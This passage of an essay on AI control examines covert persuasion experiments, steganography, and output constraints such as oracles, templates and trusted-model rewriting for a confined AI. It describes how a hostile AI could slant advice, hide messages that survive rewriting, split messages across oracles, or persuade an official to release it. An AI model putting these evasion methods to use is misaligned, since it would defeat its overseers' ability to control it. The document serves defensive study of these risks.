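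Karpov also distinguishes two other cases. One model replaced words in its reasoning with symbols such as "R" and "L", apparently for right and left. This is a cipher, because anyone can see that the symbols stand for something and can ask the model what they mean. Another model used ordinary deception, giving a monitor invented reasons in plain English for skipping a software test.

Without these cases, little evidence remains that models reason in hidden form. Karpov found only a few real examples, all in artificial settings. In one, a model had to work out which way someone in a maze was facing while writing about why nobody has found alien life, using the wording of its sentences to keep track of the direction. GPT-4.5, from early 2025, did hardly better this way than with no reasoning. Karpov considers hidden messages easier to produce than hidden reasoning, especially when models can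 coordinate beforehand.

Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap measures how much more a text helps a receiver who can decode it than one who can't. It provides a rough test of whether an experiment counts as steganography. Sol's summaries raised a practised reader's accuracy by about 74 percentage points over guessing and an unpractised reader's by about one, so the gap is roughly 73 points and the experiment counts. The gap for the loan assessments would be close to zero, because any attentive reader can pick up the negative tone.

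Counting slanted wording as steganography makes models seem better at hiding messages than they have been shown to be, and it can lead defenders to work on the wrong problem. A second person who reads a batch of loan assessments can notice that the doubts always fall on the same applicant. Nobody could detect a hidden message just by reading Sol's summaries, because each was an acceptable account of the public report.

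## Whether people are moved more by covert or by overt persuasion

A bank manager who reads a slanted loan assessment may turn the applicant down without noticing the slant, but an open argument against the applicant might have worked better or worse. A writer who has to stay unnoticed can't say very much, or say it very forcefully, though people often assume that hidden influence is stronger because nobody resists what they haven't noticed. A hostile AI would face the same trade-off between staying hidden and arguing forcefully, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of which persuades people more.

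### Messages below awareness

The oldest form of the assumption concerns subliminal messages. In September 1957 the market researcher James Vicary told a press conference that he had flashed "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" at 45,699 cinemagoers in New Jersey, for 1/3,000 of a second at a time. He said that popcorn sales had risen by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%. Vicary refused to supply his data, and nobody reproduced the result. According to the magazine Reason, he called the technique "a gimmick" in 1962 and admitted that he had too little data to be meaningful. The cinema's manager later said that no such test had taken place. The idea persisted, and in 1974 the US Federal Communications Commission declared subliminal advertising contrary to the public interest.

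Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues (1991) ran a much better test in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*. They gave commercial tapes with inaudible suggestions, which supposedly improved memory or raised self-esteem, to 237 people who wanted those improvements. The researchers swapped some of the labels, so that some people who thought they had a memory tape had a self-esteem tape. After a month, neither kind of tape had produced its claimed effect. Memory and self-esteem both improved across the whole group, whichever tape people had used, which the researchers called a placebo effect. Some people also believed they had improved in whatever the label promised. The visible label seems to have had more effect than the hidden suggestions.

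Some psychologists have defended a limited form of subliminal influence. In *What every skeptic should know about subliminal persuasion*, published in Skeptical Inquirer, Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski (1999) argued that stimuli people don't consciously perceive can affect their attitudes, judgments and behaviour. They meant laboratory priming, in which an experimenter flashes a word or picture and then looks for a small change in how people respond to something else. They excluded self-help tapes, backwards messages in music and words hidden in advertising pictures, because research had shown that none of these worked. In a later debate chapter called *Is subliminal persuasion a myth?*, Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski (2007) argued the "no" side against the social psychologist Anthony Pratkanis, who considered the evidence for subliminal persuasion either fraudulent or flawed. This exchange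 is old and a poor guide to what psychologists think today, but even the defenders claimed little effect outside the laboratory.

Priming depends on controlling exactly what a person sees and for how long. A text-only AI can't flash words on the screen, because its answer about table salt stays there for as long as the cook likes. And if a month of inaudible English messages doesn't help people who want them to work, a coded message is unlikely to persuade a cook who doesn't know it is there. This further supports the first premise of the crowding-out argument.

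### Eight weeks of quiet argument

The newer experiments are about covert persuasion. Participants could read every word, so none of these experiments is a test of steganography.

The longest of them is reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and the other usual features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving people about four weeks to get used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot was instructed to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation,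 and to spend only a sentence or two on its case.

The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, 632 people in one of these groups were assigned to have one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else talked about autumn.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved people by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary) in the intended direction, which is barely distinguishable from zero. One open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a five-point scale of agreement, these shifts are about 0.05 and 0.49 points. Velez and colleagues also treated one question, about paying every adult $1,500 a month, as if it were a referendum. The hidden argument would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

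The chatbots could persuade people. In a separate test before the launch, a single conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 standard deviations with one of the platform's two models and by 0.82 with the other.

Chances to argue were hard to find in the stealth group. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in it to hear about basic income, which they chose partly because it comes up naturally in conversations about work and money. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added economic news stories and suggested topics to every group's home screen. Without these, reaching as many people would have taken another 11 weeks. Even so, only 60% of the stealth group saw the subject mentioned, and the chatbot argued its assigned side to just 44%.

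### Rare delivery and weak argument

The tenfold gap could mean that the hidden argument worked well but few people met it. A company could then get much more persuasion by raising the topic more often. Or it could mean that the argument had little effect on the people who did meet it. The average effect on the whole group mixes the two:

average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached

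Among people who completed the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the chance of encountering the argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.068 on the people the argument reached, assuming the instruction had no effect on anyone else. If those people had moved as far as people did after an open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. The argument's failure to reach everyone therefore explains only a factor of two in the gap. The remaining factor of five arises because the argument persuaded the people it did reach less than an open conversation did.

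More exposure doesn't seem to have made people more likely to be persuaded. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but changed their views by no more.

An obvious reason the stealth chatbot was less persuasive is that it said less about basic income. The sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. But the stealth chatbot also hid its aim, and the main experiment can't show which difference mattered more.

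A smaller test on the same platform helps to separate them. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. It argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health, without revealing that it had a side, and gave the others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved people by 0.168 standard deviations. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and too small to detect after nine weeks.

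| Persuasion | How people met it | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, basic income | Passing mentions, averaged over the whole group | 0.034 |
| Hidden, basic income | Passing mentions, among people who met them | 0.068 |
| Hidden, social media | A conversation that people were paid to have on the topic | 0.168 |
| Open, basic income | One conversation on the topic | 0.36 |

When people were sure to discuss the subject, a chatbot with a hidden aim had an effect about five times as large as the stealth chatbot's average and nearly half as large as the open conversation's. This suggests that secrecy weakened persuasion less than having to argue in passing did. The evidence is tentative because the two tests used different topics, and the social media test compared a one-sided chatbot with one that also described harms. The researchers also hadn't registered their plan for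 the social media test in advance.

The comparison also favours the open conversation because people answered the questions about basic income immediately after it, whereas someone in the stealth group might have seen the last argument weeks before. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36–42% of the effect of an open conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect on opinions about basic income faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14, roughly four times the stealth effect instead of ten. The stealth effect would presumably fade too once the arguments stopped. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have measured how much of each effect remained, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

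The stealth group were slightly more inclined than the control group to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The corresponding differences for the open conversation were 1.28 and 1.55, so the secrecy mostly worked. The researchers conclude that a company wanting a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and either would make the effort easier to catch. Both a small effect and a greater risk of being caught look unattractive for a company with millions of customers to lose, but losing customers may not deter a hostile AI that needs one decision from one person.

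### Sponsored books

A shopping assistant can promote a product right away, because the customer has asked for a recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. A fifth of the books, chosen at random, were "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page and the rest talked to one of five leading AI models.

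The researchers also asked people whether the system had been biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. Each person's detection score was the percentage of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

| What the system did | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
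| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The figure would be about 20% by chance alone. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no reliable difference, so the persuasion came from what the models wrote about the books. All five models were about equally persuasive.

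The last two rows are the fairest comparison of open and hidden persuasion, because the researchers randomly assigned volunteers from the same group to one or the other. Open persuasion was more effective by about 15 percentage points. Hidden persuasion still did much better than listing sponsored books first, and fewer than one person in six reported any bias.

The models wrote differently when they had to hide their aim. When they were free to persuade, they described sponsored books in 67 more words than other books, on average. When they had to be subtle, the difference fell to 29 words. The subtle models also tailored their praise to the customer less and described the other books less flatly. According to Salvi and colleagues, these and similar changes account for over 90% of the subtle models' loss in persuasiveness. Secrecy itself seems to matter little compared with the persuasive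 writing that a secretive model has to leave out, much as the stealth chatbot had to leave out most of its argument about basic income.

Concealment also reduced detection less than one might expect. It roughly halved both the models' advantage over the search page, from 39 points to 18, and the detection score, from 17.9% to 9.5%. For an advertiser, who can survive some complaints, the lower risk of detection doesn't make up for the lost persuasion. It could for an AI that expects to be shut down the first time anyone notices.

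The most effective techniques mostly made the alternatives less appealing. Customers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model attached caveats to the other books or described them perfunctorily. This is only an association, since each model chose its own techniques in response to the customer. Even so, someone checking answers for manipulation could miss these techniques, because a dull description of a good book contains nothing false. An AI could steer the cook away from doctors by recommending itself warmly and mentioning the doctor in half a sentence.

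The warning and labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which could easily be chance. The comparison is also a little less secure because the unlabelled version ran in January and the labelled one in February, with different volunteers. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people learn about the book from a label but get no help recognising the chatbot's talk as persuasion. Some models presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Orchinik and Rand's warning about political chatbots worked considerably better, so this result doesn't mean that every warning fails.

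Even with labels on the screen, the detection score reached only 35.1%. Some people probably saw the labels but didn't count a labelled advertisement as bias. The score therefore partly measures what people are willing to call bias, and may understate how much they noticed.

At the end, people could keep their book or take a dollar instead. About a third kept the book, and persuasion made no reliable difference to that share. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had been exposed to persuasion and by 1 point among people who had used the search page. So most people who had wanted the book still wanted it. But the book was a free e-book, so a bad choice mattered little, and people would probably take more care when choosing something like a pension.

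### Hidden aims in everyday advice

The experiment closest to the cook's situation is in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026). In it, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each picked an ordinary request for advice about money, health, work, privacy or relationships, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim that would harm the user, such as making a lonely person depend on the chatbot instead of on friends. In others the aim was benign, such as encouraging that person to seek support offline. A third set had no hidden aim. Before and after each conversation, people rated on a 100-point scale how far they believed a statement related to the aim.

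Across conversations with a hidden aim, beliefs moved 5.8 points in the intended direction, compared with 1.4 points in conversations without one. Harmful hidden aims moved beliefs by about 10 points, while benign ones had almost no effect.

Shen and colleagues point out that most people already agree with benign statements, such as that rest is important, so their views can't shift much further. Someone who starts out rejecting a harmful idea can shift a lot. The finding therefore doesn't mean that people are drawn to bad advice. It is still uncomfortable, because a hostile AI would mostly promote ideas that people don't yet hold.

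The experiment had no openly persuasive version, so it can't show directly whether hiding the aim helped or hurt. Its results can still be roughly compared with those of other experiments by putting them all on a 100-point scale. The open conversation about basic income moved people by about 12 points, and the average open conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments moved them by 9.4. The harmful advice moved people by between 8 and 9 points, after subtracting the drift in conversations without a hidden aim. The topics and questions differ too much to rank these figures, but the hidden aims were clearly not ten times weaker. People who got the harmful advice had brought the subject up themselves and stayed on it for several turns, which rarely happened with the stealth chatbot.

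Velez and colleagues' main result therefore depends on the setting. It applies to a company that wants to slip politics into conversations about recipes and travel, but it gives little reassurance to someone who asks an untrusted AI for advice on the same subject the AI would mislead them about.

### Why open argument works, and its cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues ran by far the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with an AI that was trying to change their minds. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the AI's model, training and instructions to find out which of these affected how persuasive it was.

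Facts, or at least claims that looked like facts, persuaded people most. When the researchers told a model to concentrate on information and evidence, it moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values were less persuasive than information. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. A chatbot can produce such claims faster than any human debater, and one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation.

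Later training affected persuasiveness more than size did. The researchers estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would gain 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. They also had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies from a small open model at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with one of the GPT-4o versions.

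AI can also persuade people without a live conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than reading a fixed 200-word message from it. That was a gain of 41%, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. Limiting a confined AI to one written answer, with no follow-up questions, would therefore weaken its persuasion, but most of the effect would remain.

The most persuasive settings were also less accurate. When the researchers combined everything that made the AI more persuasive, it moved people by an estimated 15.9 points and made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had between five and six claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Anyone checking the more persuasive AI's answers would therefore have six or seven false or doubtful claims to find per conversation, instead of one.

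But the errors don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims helped after controlling for the total number of claims. A hostile AI could presumably choose only true facts that favour its side and lose little of its effect, and fact-checking would catch it less reliably than an AI that makes careless errors.

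Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. Giving the models people's opinions, and in some versions their age and politics, added less than one point in every test. Shen and colleagues found no benefit from tailoring, even with personality scores and life goals. In the bookshop, by contrast, conversations with more tailoring ended in more sponsored choices. The most likely explanation is that a reader's taste in novels is a much better reason to choose one than a voter's age is to support a tax.

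These results strongly support the second premise of the crowding-out argument, that readable argument changes minds. But the participants were paid, and as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't clear how many people would sit through a dense political discussion with a chatbot in their own time. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

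### A single official instead of an average voter

Only a few people decide what a confined AI may do, and these averages may not predict how any one of them would respond. Suppose an official who must decide whether to give the AI internet access asks it for a risk assessment. The official has already raised the subject, so the AI doesn't have to wait for an opening, as the stealth chatbot did. It can also write at length without looking suspicious, because a risk assessment is supposed to be long and full of facts.

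The 21-point change in the imaginary referendum is equivalent to about one person in five switching sides after one open conversation. An official who was no harder to persuade than those voters would be a poor safeguard. But officials should be harder to persuade. The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and participants lost nothing by changing a survey answer. An official would have professional views about AI, colleagues to consult and a great deal to lose.

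Sustained pressure could work the other way. Most of these experiments lasted a single session. Participants in the eight-week one had an average of about one persuasive conversation each, so it shows very little about what daily argument would do. The tests of tailoring relied on questionnaires, or on what people wrote in a few minutes. An AI that had worked with the same official for a year would have evidence of which arguments had succeeded before and which colleagues the official trusted. Nobody has measured how much more persuasive this would make it, and a study that tried to would have trouble getting ethics approval.

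Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in the text, which gives the defender an advantage. Outside auditors could put the same questions to a chatbot repeatedly and notice when its answers began to favour one side. This method suits a product with millions of users better than a confined AI that writes one risk assessment for one official. Auditors would have no ordinary answers to compare that assessment with, so they would have to judge it on its own.

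## Limiting the form an answer may take

An output constraint is a rule on the form, length or wording of an answer that applies before anyone reads it. For example, an official who doesn't want to judge a long risk assessment can write down four possible decisions about internet access, from refusing it to granting it in full, and have the AI name one. The AI can then no longer fill pages with well-chosen facts, but it can still name the wrong decision, and the official loses the reasons that might have shown it was wrong. Every output constraint removes something useful, and some of those that work best against hidden messages do almost nothing to prevent persuasion.

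### Choosing from a list that people wrote

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an AI that must pick its answer from a list a low-bandwidth oracle. People write the list, leaving out anything that might help the AI escape. In the strictest version, the list is just "yes" and "no". The forum post *AI box question* shows the appeal. Its writer believes that a superintelligence with a text terminal could do anything to a human, but can't see what risk remains if it has to choose from a few stock replies.

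An AI that must answer from a list can't write its own prose and so can make almost no argument, but it still chooses the item. For the salt question, the list might be lemon juice, vinegar, herbs and a potassium-based substitute. A sensible person could suggest any of these, but the potassium substitute can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease, and a one-item answer has no room for a warning. If the AI somehow knew that the cook had kidney disease, it could do harm with an answer that everyone had approved. The people writing the list therefore have to consider who will act on each item, as well as whether it looks harmless.

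The AI also needs a reason to choose well. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, it names the company whose shares will do best over the next week, and its reward is

*R* = (*n* − *r*) / (*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of companies on the list and *r* is the place in which the chosen company finishes. With five companies, naming the winner earns 1, naming the third earns 0.5 and naming the last earns nothing.

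If investors trust the oracle, they will buy whatever company it names in answer to this question, so the AI could pick the company that its endorsement would help most. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anybody hears it. The worst questions let the AI make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

Some useful questions, such as which research project to fund, have no obvious right answer even afterwards. One proposed solution is to fund both the AI's choice and a project picked at random, then reward the AI according to how much better its choice turns out. Judges can compare the two using their own opinion. In *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) used a similar example when he offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such oracles. He acknowledged that users can't ask whatever they like or hold a long discussion to clarify terms. A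 list of options also contains only ideas that somebody has already had, so the AI could rank ten known vaccines but not propose an eleventh.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, lets the AI give long answers but removes its reason to influence the reader. Suppose the question is how much profit a company will make this year. The AI gives a figure, and a random process that it can't predict then decides whether anyone will read it. Usually the operator switches the AI off with a reward of zero, and only then reads the answer. Occasionally, say one time in a hundred, there is an "erasure", which means that nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it instead, waits until the real profit is known, and rewards the AI for being close.

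The reward rule is

*R* = *I*ₑ × *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *o* is the AI's answer and *F* is the true figure. *I*ₑ is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means its average is highest when the AI gives the figure it expects. A common one is −(*F* − *o*)². If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 is wrong by 2 either way and scores −4. An answer of 8 scores 0 half the time and −16 the other half, for an average of −8.

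If *p* is the probability of an erasure, the AI's expected reward is

*p* × (its average score when nobody reads the answer)

The AI can't change *p*. It also can't change the profit in the cases that count towards its reward, because an answer that nobody reads has no effect on the company. It can therefore increase its reward only by predicting well. A message that tricks a reader into releasing the AI gets no reward, because the reward is already fixed at zero when someone reads the answer. If nobody reads it, the message scores badly as a prediction.

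Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people heard a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would make 6 with nobody hearing a prediction, the counterfactual oracle should predict 6. Once people hear that prediction, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accuracy when people hear its predictions could predict 10.5 and be exactly right, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero in the erasures, when nobody heard its predictions, but not in the other cases, because hearing the predictions changed the profits.

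Forecasting what would happen if nobody heard the forecast is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent what is predicted. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the AI uses for planning.

The original design restricts what people can ask, because the automatic system has to find the true answer. People can ask an oracle whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. They also may not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might then be predicting a world in which people act on the second one's answer.

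The cook could still get advice in ordinary prose if the oracle predicted what a dietitian would say about replacing salt. This adapts an entry in Armstrong's contest, in which the oracle would predict the best posts that people would write on a research forum. After an erasure, a real dietitian would write a reply and a program would measure how similar it was to the oracle's prediction. The cook would get a readable answer, but the oracle would have no reason to make it better than the dietitian's.

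The design depends on the AI pursuing only its reward for the current question. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the work, someone described an oracle that answers every question with an escape message until a person reads one, and then collects the maximum reward. Armstrong replied that the reward period ends before anybody reads the message. The commenter asked whether this assumed that the AI would cooperate, and Armstrong answered that developers can build the oracle this way because they give it its goal.

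Wei Dai was less confident. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai noted that training may produce a model whose goals differ from what the training rewarded, and thought it wrong or misleading to call the two designs "safe and useful". This seems to me the most serious objection for current language models, because developers can choose what to reward but can't directly set the model's goals.

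A contestant called cousin_it raised a stranger problem. If the oracle predicts a message that people are due to write next year, but a hostile AI takes over before then, the AI would write the message and the oracle would deliver it today. Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If an option on the list would stop the hostile AI, the oracle might advise against it, because the AI could later give the oracle the highest possible reward.

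### Templates, length limits and needless variation

A template fixes the sentences and leaves a few blanks. For the salt question it might read "Replace the salt with ___, using ___ per serving", followed by a dietitian's warning about kidney disease. If the AI chooses from four ingredients and eight amounts, it has 32 possible answers, or 5 bits. Like a list, a template removes most persuasion because it leaves no room for an argument, but it keeps the warning that a bare list loses. Somebody has to write a template for every kind of question, so templates suit a pharmacy's helpline better than a research laboratory.

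A length limit is easier to impose because it works for any question. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) describes experiments with 6,923 people in which AI models were more persuasive than human experts. The models beat elite debaters, whom the researchers had coached with the AI's help, by 4.1 percentage points. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, this lead fell to zero. People also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it.

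The restriction removed the AI's advantage in quantity, but the AI was still as persuasive as a well-prepared debater, so the restriction offers little protection against a hostile AI. Because the experiment limited length and speed together, it can't show how much a word limit would do alone. Hackenburg and colleagues found that fixed 200-word messages kept most of the effect of a conversation, which suggests that the limit would have to be very tight. A word limit is more dependable against hidden messages, because halving the number of places where the AI can choose a wording halves the number of bits it can hide. However, a very short answer is likely to lose its warnings and qualifications first.

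Developers can also penalise variation that serves no purpose. A penalty on unpredictable wording would discourage an AI from switching between synonyms to encode a hidden message, but it works less well where good answers vary. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, suggest penalising an AI when it illustrates an idea with an unusual example instead of the standard one, or when it uses a large prime number that doesn't come from a common cryptographic library. This is a loose version of Christiano's protocol for leaving only one acceptable answer. Readers would lose some good examples, and an AI could still make the most standard argument for a bad decision.

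### Rewriting by a second, trusted model

All of these rules restrict what the untrusted AI may write. Another approach lets it write freely and has a second model reword the answer before anyone sees it. If the hidden message depends on the choice between "vinegar is useful" and "vinegar works well", the second model makes its own choice and the message is lost.

Roger and Greenblatt measured how well rewriting answers removed hidden messages with the models of 2023. A program hid a random string of bits in each answer to a set of ordinary questions. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the answer, and a decoder that knew the hiding method tried to recover the string. The defence needs a rewriter too weak to read the message and pass it on, so most of the hiding programs used GPT-4, a stronger model. The programs could also use tools and shared secrets that a model might not have by itself, so the results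 were meant to be a cautious estimate of what could get through.

Several methods hid multiple bits in each answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After the answers were rewritten, almost all of the methods carried fewer than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per thousand characters. At 2 bits per answer, RationalSieve's page of nanobot instructions, which is roughly 3,000 bits, would need about 1,500 answers. The most effective rewriter also saw the original question and kept only what was relevant to it.

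Rewriting reduced the quality of answers more for some kinds of question than for others. On mathematics problems, the rewritten text kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, judged by how good the working looked. On open-ended requests, the rewritten answers did 8% worse in comparisons with a reference answer. Rewriting added about 5% to the price of running GPT-4 and 50% to the waiting time. Roger and Greenblatt expected rewriting to reduce quality more where exact wording matters, as in poetry.

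Roger and Greenblatt also saw that a weak rewriter can't change everything. If the AI explains an idea with an example, the rewriter may be unable to find another that fits. In code, it may be unable to determine whether two steps can be safely swapped, so it has to leave them in the order the AI chose. A much stronger AI would make more choices that its rewriter couldn't safely change. They did not test answers designed to attack the rewriter itself.

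### Messages that survive rewriting

Most of the messages in those tests depended on surface features of the text. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) studies messages carried by how a model reasons from one step to the next. A rewriter meant to preserve the reasoning will tend to preserve these messages too.

Zhou and May tested four open models on mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The sender and decoder used a prearranged code, and each piece of reasoning carried around four to six bits. Ordinary rewriting changed the words but often left the whole message intact. In a further test, they told the rewriter which habit of reasoning carried the message and instructed it to remove that habit. The table gives the percentage of messages that the decoder recovered perfectly.

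| Model | Mathematics, ordinary rewriting | Science, ordinary rewriting | Science, rewriter told of the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53.6% | 99.0% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.6% | 89.4% | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 30.4% | 91.9% | 20.2% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 66.4% | 89.4% | 19.7% |

Telling the rewriter about the strategy cut recovery by 58 to 72 points. This brought recovery much closer to the one-in-16 chance of guessing four bits blindly, but it remained above that level, so some of the message was still getting through. The test also favoured the defender, who would normally have to guess which habit mattered. Zhou and May tested this defence against only one habit.

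The rewriter in these tests may have removed less than most would, since messages carried by stock phrases, which rewriting is supposed to destroy, also survived in 76–90% of the science answers. Results also depended heavily on which model did the rewriting. When MiMo rewrote the answers to the mathematics problems, instead of each model rewriting its own, recovery fell by 38 points for DeepSeek and rose by 29 for Qwen. A developer relying on rewriting should test the particular pair of models. The 2023 figure of 2 bits per answer is not a safe guide to how much a 2026 model could get through.

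Forbidding the models to write out their reasoning would close this route, but it lowered their accuracy by 20 to 43 points. The developer of a confined AI can keep more of that accuracy by letting it reason at length, releasing only the final answer, and deleting the rest. The reader then loses the explanation, which matters little for a number that a program can check but a great deal for advice.

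### Why rewriting leaves persuasion alone

Anwar and colleagues instruct one of their rewriting models to preserve "Every fact, claim, argument, nuance, hedging, tone, and intent". If the original says "roughly 37%", the new version has to give the same figure with the same uncertainty. Everything else, including the sentence structure and punctuation, should be the model's own.

Rewriting an answer this way is a good method of removing a hidden message, but it leaves a persuasive one intact. The cook would still read advice to give up blood-pressure tablets, in different words. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the most persuasive conversations were those with the most factual claims, and a faithful rewriter keeps every claim. It might even make a clumsy argument easier to follow. For rewriting, at least, this supports the third premise of the crowding-out argument, that measures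 against concealed messages leave readable argument intact. The premise is false for lists and templates, which remove both concealed messages and readable argument.

Rewriting could still weaken some covert persuasion. A rewriter that keeps only what is relevant to the question might cut a remark urging the cook to bring all future health questions to the AI, since it has nothing to do with salt. Rewriting would also break any trick that relies on one exact phrase. But a slanted answer to the cook's question is relevant, so the relevance rule would not exclude it. Roger and Greenblatt, and Zhou and May, counted hidden bits and checked the quality of the answers, but neither pair measured whether rewriting makes a text less persuasive.

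A developer could tell the rewriter to drop the arguments and keep only the neutral facts. This would help against crude rhetoric but not against a one-sided selection of true facts. It would also spoil the answer for a user who wanted the arguments.

### Many small answers

Limits on a single answer can give a false sense of security if the AI gives many of them. A choice between four options carries 2 bits, so twenty such answers carry

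20 × 2 = 40 bits

which is exactly as much as the free paragraph about salt, with its trillion possible wordings.

| Form of answer | Bits per answer | Answers needed for 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 40 |
| One of 4 options | 2 | 20 |
| One of 1,024 options | 10 | 4 |
| Free paragraph with 20 four-way choices | 40 | 1 |

An answer that carries 2 bits after rewriting carries as much information as a choice from the four-option list, so 20 rewritten answers would also be enough. A limit therefore has to cover everything the AI sends to the same decoder, no matter how many weeks the answers span.

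An AI can hide a message by swapping synonyms without making its advice worse. But if each of the 20 questions has one right answer, the AI has to give wrong answers to spell out a message. A random 40-bit message would make 15 of the 20 answers wrong on average. Questions with one checkable answer are therefore much safer than questions about matters of taste.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn about a similar problem when several oracles each answer part of a question. Suppose a developer believes that any 5-bit message is safe but needs an answer from a list of 1,024, which takes 10 bits. One oracle could supply the first five bits and another the last five. Each half would be harmless, but together they could form a dangerous message that leads to the release of both oracles. The developer can prevent this by checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second. If only the complete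 answer can be checked, the oracles could collude.

### How many bits it would take to persuade someone

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest building the list of permitted answers by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. Nobody knows that length. A LessWrong user called aphyer tried to put bounds on it in *A BOXED AI*, starting from an AI that is probably friendly but that nobody can safely release.

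For the lower limit, aphyer asked readers whether a single "yes" or "no" could make them let the AI out. If not, one bit is safe. For the upper limit, aphyer took an AI-box game in which the gatekeeper gave in after a conversation of about 14,000 words, or 140,000 bits at roughly 10 bits per word. The safe amount is presumably somewhere in this very wide range. The upper figure overstates what the AI player needed, because the 14,000 words included the gatekeeper's own.

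One commenter rejected the question, arguing that an AI with 14,000 words to argue its case might succeed, while an AI with 140,000 chances to say "rain or no rain" would certainly fail. Both send about the same number of bits. Somebody answered that the AI could encode a message in the forecasts and that the operator or a colleague would eventually look for it. This is possible, but the AI would then be hiding a message instead of persuading openly, and it would need a curious decoder and a great many wrong forecasts. I think the first commenter was right. The number of bits measures how many different messages an AI could send, but we can learn very little from it about how any of them would affect a reader.

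The same commenter doubted that a strict limit would stay strict, because if the forecasts worked well, people would want to use the AI for more things. Competitors with looser rules would add to the pressure to relax the limit. Another commenter thought that an oracle limited to yes or no would still be very valuable, and pointed out that for a patient operator, "one bit at a time is unlimited bits".

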